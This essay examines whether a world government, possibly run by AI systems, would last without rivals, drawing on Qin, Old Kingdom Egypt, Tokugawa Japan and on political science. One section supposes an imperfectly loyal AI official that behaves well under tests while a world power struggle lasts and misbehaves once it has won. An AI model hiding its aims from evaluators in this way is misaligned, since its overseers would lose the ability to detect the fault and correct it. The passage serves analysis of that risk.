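Qin conquered the last of six rival Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC. After the First Emperor died in 210 BC, his chancellor and a palace eunuch forged an order for the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The next year a band of conscripts rebelled after rain delayed them on their way to a frontier garrison. The historian Sima Qian wrote about a century later that the penalty for lateness was death, though surviving Qin laws on labour service prescribe only fines. Within about a year, rebels had revived all six kingdoms. The eunuch had the chancellor executed and drove the new emperor to suicide, and the dynasty surrendered in 206 BC.

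Qin had eliminated its rivals' armies, but people were still attached to the old kingdoms, most of which had fallen less than twenty years earlier. Qin also kept preparing for war, with a large army in the north against the Xiongnu, a nomadic people, and it conscripted huge numbers of labourers for walls, roads and the emperor's tomb.

Egypt's Old Kingdom lasted about five centuries, protected by its deserts, and no foreign conqueror ended it. Provincial offices became hereditary. The long reign of Pepi II may have left the succession confused, and low Nile floods may have caused famine. Historians disagree about how much each mattered. The country split between rival kings in the north and south, and a southern king reunited it around 2050 BC.

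The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. From the 1630s they expelled most Europeans and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, though limited trade continued with the Dutch, the Chinese and the Koreans. They controlled some 260 regional lords by making them spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. After a large revolt in 1637–38, Japan had no major war for more than two hundred years.

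American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate signed treaties that many Japanese thought humiliating. In 1862 it relaxed the attendance rule, partly so that the lords could spend more on coastal defence, and let the hostages go home. When it tried to restore the rule two years later, many lords ignored it. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western weapons, formed an alliance and overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The foreigners' arrival had discredited the regime and led it to give up its best control over the lords, although no foreign power conquered Japan and the country didn't break up.

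| Regime | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 15 years | Revolt, after a contested succession |
| Old Kingdom Egypt | About 500 years | Division between rival kings |
| Tokugawa Japan | 265 years | Revolt by domains, after foreign fleets arrived |

Qin and Egypt show that a state can fall apart without a strong foreign enemy, but the three cases are not enough to tell whether such states last longer than others. They lasted 260 years on average, close to the 220 Arbesman found for ancient empires. If all three had faced the same constant risk of collapse, their lifespans would be compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 110 to 1,260 years. Qin is also hardly a random choice, since historians remember it partly because it collapsed so quickly.

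Tokugawa Japan is the most informative of the three for an AI regime. Its controls worked while foreign powers stayed away, and the lords who overthrew it had lived under its rule all along. A world government would face no foreign fleet, but it might likewise contain groups that could challenge it if something else weakened its control.

### Government without competitors

The lock-in writers and Hanson agree that a world government would escape foreign pressure, but they disagree about what would follow. In a piece for Forethought, MacAskill argues that worldwide institutions could be more persistent because they would not face this pressure, which has historically been an important cause of change. Hanson had already argued on Overcoming Bias that as the threat of outside competition weakens, politicians become freer to focus on internal conflicts and rent-seeking (using political power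 to gain wealth without producing any). He also expects a world government to include more diverse populations, which would make consensus harder and might lead to armed rebellion.

Rent-seeking does not necessarily bring a government down. In the same essay, Hanson says that governments without competitors are freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. In another essay on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that a world government with no outside threats could more easily preserve itself, even if it were harmful, though it might also promise more than it could deliver.

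In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that a world government of the kinds that exist today "probably wouldn't last long", because such governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow. But he worries about one run by futarchy, his proposal that people should choose goals and betting markets should choose the policies. If its goal was to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it might be quite effective at preventing rivals. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a world government run by people in the usual way. An AI regime might be competent enough to escape this objection, if it avoided the rot he expects in large systems.

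A world government would also leave its subjects with nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* objects that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". Rebels would have no refuge, which would help the regime. But its most discontented subjects would also have to stay, whereas an ordinary dictatorship might be glad to see them leave.

### If defence beats attack

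Conquest might also end without a world government. MacAskill suggests in the same Forethought essay that several regimes could last side by side under defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier and requires fewer resources than seizing it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, no new weapon could take it away.

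MacAskill thinks this might happen through the settlement of space. If a star system is very hard to conquer, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely, so the original division of the stars would determine who held power in the long term. Allocating systems on a first-come basis would most benefit the groups with the most power at the time, while auctioning them would most benefit the richest. He estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would probably take no more energy than the Sun produces in minutes or hours, so settlement could begin early.

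A state that is safe from conquest can still break up. The Soviet Union fell apart even though nuclear weapons made invading it almost unthinkable. A regime in a well-defended star system could still receive messages designed to corrupt its officials.

Strong defences would also help provinces that wanted to leave. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. A capital with a strength of 100 can then retake any province with a strength below about 33. If better defensive technology raises the ratio to ten, a province needs a strength of only 10 to be safe from the capital. The capital would be safer from foreign regimes but less able to retake a breakaway province, so it would depend more on its governors' loyalty.

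### Struggle and cohesion

Enemies may strengthen a regime, which is another reason to doubt that it would benefit from having none. Some political scientists think, as Ibn Khaldun did in his theory of asabiyya, that shared danger holds a ruling group together. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way argue that radical attempts to transform society provoke intense counter-revolutionary conflict, which first threatens a new regime and then fosters unity and state-building. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says that leaders such as Lenin, Stalin and Mao built very strong institutions because they had recklessly made enemies.

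The regimes that survive the conflict tend to have a cohesive elite, a strong and loyal security force, and no rival organisations left at home. These features protect them against defections, coups and mass protest. Levitsky and Way point out that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century began in violent revolution.

In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues statistically analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. According to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15. If the risk of a regime ending were the same every year, it would be about 2.5% a year for revolutionary regimes and 6.7% for the others. Some of these regimes were still in power in 2015, so the averages understate how long they will last.

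Conflict also destroys some regimes before it can strengthen them. The Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 fell within months, and neither the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia nor the first Taliban government in Afghanistan survived its wars.

It is less clear that danger makes the survivors cohesive. In a review also titled *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov notes that Rwanda's and Eritrea's regimes have lasted without a cohesive elite, and that Algeria's, helped by oil, lasted six decades with only one of the three supports. He adds that five of the six regimes with all three were unquestionably communist. Most East European communist governments also had all three, although scholars do not usually class them as revolutionary. Communist methods of organisation might therefore explain part of what Levitsky and Way attribute to conflict.

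Their theory also concerns how regimes begin, so it does not imply that a government would fall apart when its last enemy disappeared. A security force built during a war can keep working in peacetime.

### Whether loyal agents need an enemy

A common enemy restrains people who have aims of their own. Suppose an official could gain 10 by diverting military supplies. With an enemy on the border, the theft would raise the chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, and he would lose 100 if defeated. His expected loss of 20 is greater than his gain, so he leaves the supplies alone. Once the enemy is gone, the theft no longer risks defeat, so he takes the supplies.

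An AI official with no private aims would gain nothing from stealing, so it would behave the same with or without an enemy. A regime of such officials could have a cohesive elite and a loyal security force from the start, without needing a war to produce them. To that extent, the evidence from revolutionary regimes would not apply to it.

This changes if the official is imperfectly loyal. Suppose training had accidentally left it with a private aim worth 1. While the regime had an enemy, the official's fear of defeat would outweigh that aim by twenty to one. Without an enemy, only its concern for the regime or the risk of an inspection would restrain it. A model could therefore behave well throughout the struggle for world power and begin to misbehave after winning it. Tests run during the struggle would not reveal this unless they simulated a world without enemies and the model believed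 the simulation.

Without an outside rival, any humans at the top would be more likely to fall out with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies until they defeated Germany and Japan, and became opponents within a few years. If a coalition of countries, each with its own AI army, won control of the world, the soldiers' loyalty would make a split more dangerous, because each army would obey its own country's leaders.

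MacAskill's remedy is a treaty that AI systems enforce. Each country would build its military and police systems to obey the treaty, and the countries would inspect each other's systems to confirm this. They would have to do so while a common enemy still gave them a reason to trust each other, but they might be reluctant to let an ally inspect their weapons during a war.
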